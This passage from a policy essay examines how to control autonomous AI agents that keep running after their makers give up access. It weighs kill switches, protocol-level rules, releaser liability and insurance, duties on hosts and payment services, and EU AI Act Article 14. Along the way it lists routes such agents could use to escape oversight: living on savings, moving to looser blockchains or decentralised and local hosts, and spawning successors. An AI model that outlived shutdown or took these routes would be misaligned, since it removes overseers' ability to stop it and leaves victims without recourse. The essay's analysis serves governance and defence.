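Several of the other recommendations, such as building kill switches and testing for sovereign agents, mainly help companies that already want to stay in control. The response group could do more about people who don't. It is modeled on the Conficker Working Group, formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm that had infected millions of machines. Conficker looked for instructions at web addresses that it computed each day, and the group blocked or registered those addresses in advance. This kept the worm's creators from using it, but many machines stayed infected for years. An agent that plans for itself wouldn't need to fetch instructions, so a similar group would have to focus on the agent's hosts, model suppliers and money.

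Setting up the group early would also address a concern that the same three authors raised in March 2026. In CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, they warned that businesses might adopt agents too cautiously or press on until a serious breach forced a disruptive correction.

### Rules built into the system

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, begin with two ways ordinary law can fail. The first, which they call the accountability gap, is that nobody can be identified to hold responsible. The second, the incapacitation gap, is that the authorities know who is responsible, but that person can no longer change the running system. A maker who releases an agent under their own name and gives up all access creates only the incapacitation gap.

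Hu and Rong propose building rules into the protocols, the shared technical standards through which agents trade and use resources. Such rules would constrain agents whether or not they knew about them or chose to obey, as a barrier down the middle of a road constrains all drivers. Hu and Rong discuss two draft Ethereum standards that work in a similar way. ERC-8004 sets up registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work, and an unregistered agent cannot build up a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job.

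Neither standard is widely used, and both govern only agents that take part. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents may move to a blockchain with looser rules. They present ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap. This overstates what it does, because an agent that doesn't get paid can keep running on its savings. A registry could do more if it admitted only agents whose attested code contained a working group stop, such as the four-of-seven arrangement described earlier. Builders who wanted customers would then have a reason to include a stop.

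Such rules would bind people who never voted for them, so Hu and Rong set four ethical conditions:

- **Legitimacy:** whoever writes the rules needs proper authority to do so. Votes weighted by token holdings are a poor source of it, since they favour the rich and exclude people who hold none.
- **Contestability:** people can challenge the rules and change them, for instance through an upgrade process or an expiry date.
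- **Transparency:** the public can read a plain account of the values and trade-offs in the rules, as well as the code.
- **Non-domination:** nobody can use control of the rules to wield arbitrary power over others, whether they are designers, wealthy token-holders or the operators of powerful machines.

They admit that no existing proposal meets all of these. Contestability is especially awkward for builders because people who can change a rule can be pressured to change it, which was the builders' original objection to off switches.

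Protocol rules also need ordinary law more than the argument first suggests, because someone has to get chip makers and blockchain developers to adopt them. Hu and Rong accept that this takes institutions. They argue more persuasively that these companies and developers are relatively few and much easier to find than an agent's anonymous maker.

### Making the releaser pay

Liability puts pressure on the person who decides whether to release the agent, but existing American law may not clearly impose it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports a debate over whether to hold AI companies responsible for their agents' break-ins through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or new federal laws. The Act mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so a maker whose agent started hacking months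 after release could say they never intended it. A new law could avoid this problem by making the maker liable for releasing the agent, whatever they intended.

Hu and Rong doubt that punishment deters in such cases, since Tornado Cash kept running after its developer was convicted. But deterrence is meant to discourage future developers, and punishment may still do that even if it cannot stop a program that is already running.

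A harder problem is that people can't pay more than they have. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm, an average of $500,000. A releaser who could pay in full would have a strong reason not to release it. One with only $50,000 to lose faces an average cost of $2,500, and one whom nobody can identify faces almost none. Compulsory insurance would help when the releaser has little money, because an insurer would have to cover the whole $10 million and would probably ask how anyone could stop the agent. It wouldn't deter anonymous releasers unless hosts refused to run uninsured agents.

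Hu and Rong also discuss the "algorithmic corporation", a proposed type of company that people own and AI systems run. It would give victims someone to sue, but suing the owners wouldn't stop an agent that the owners couldn't control.

### Hosts and payment services

Every agent runs on a machine, and most need to pay for one, so lawmakers can act against an agent whose maker has disappeared by placing duties on hosts and payment services. A law could require hosts to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and to switch off an agent within a set time of a valid order. It could also require stablecoin issuers to freeze the agent's money on the same terms.

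The host can't see what is running inside the enclave. It can still know who pays the bill, and as a condition of service it could require an attestation before accepting a sealed program from an unidentified customer. Nobody would have to break the enclave open. The host would still need to learn that the agent was doing harm, and Verma's point about detection applies here too.

Agents can also look for hosts that the rules don't cover. Hu and Rong give the decentralised hardware markets Akash and io.net as examples, and add that a small desktop computer can run a model with 27 billion parameters where no cloud company can see it.

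But a duty needn't cover every host to make a difference. In the earlier example, the agent earned $200 a week and paid $168 a week to run a model. If most hosts turned the agent away and the rest could therefore charge 20 per cent more, the model would cost about $202 a week, and the agent would lose money. A richer agent could absorb the increase, at least for a while. Tornado Cash had no rent to pay, but pressure on the companies around it still reduced its use.

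### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to intervene, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The rule does not yet apply, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

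Most of the unstoppable agents launched so far would fall outside it, because posting jokes and trading tokens are not on the list. An agent that decided who could have a loan probably would be covered, even if nobody was operating it. The Act places the duty of design on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, whether or not they charge for it. An agent with no operator can still have had a provider, so anyone who launched an unstoppable credit-scoring agent in the EU after the deadline would be in breach from the first day. A group stop might satisfy the article if the group's members could act quickly enough, but no court has considered the question.

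Article 14 is much less useful after launch. A provider who has given up all access can't add a stop button, and an anonymous one won't respond to regulators. If the agent creates successors, it is unclear who their provider is, because the Act defines a provider as a person, company or public body, which an AI agent is not. Hu and Rong note a similar gap in the Act's exemptions for open-source models, which are written for identifiable providers and don't mention pseudonymous developers or agents that sustain themselves.

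In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) see a wider gap in how Europe governs autonomous agents and call for a strategy to monitor them in real time. Monitoring could at least help the authorities identify which host to contact when there is no longer a provider they can fine.
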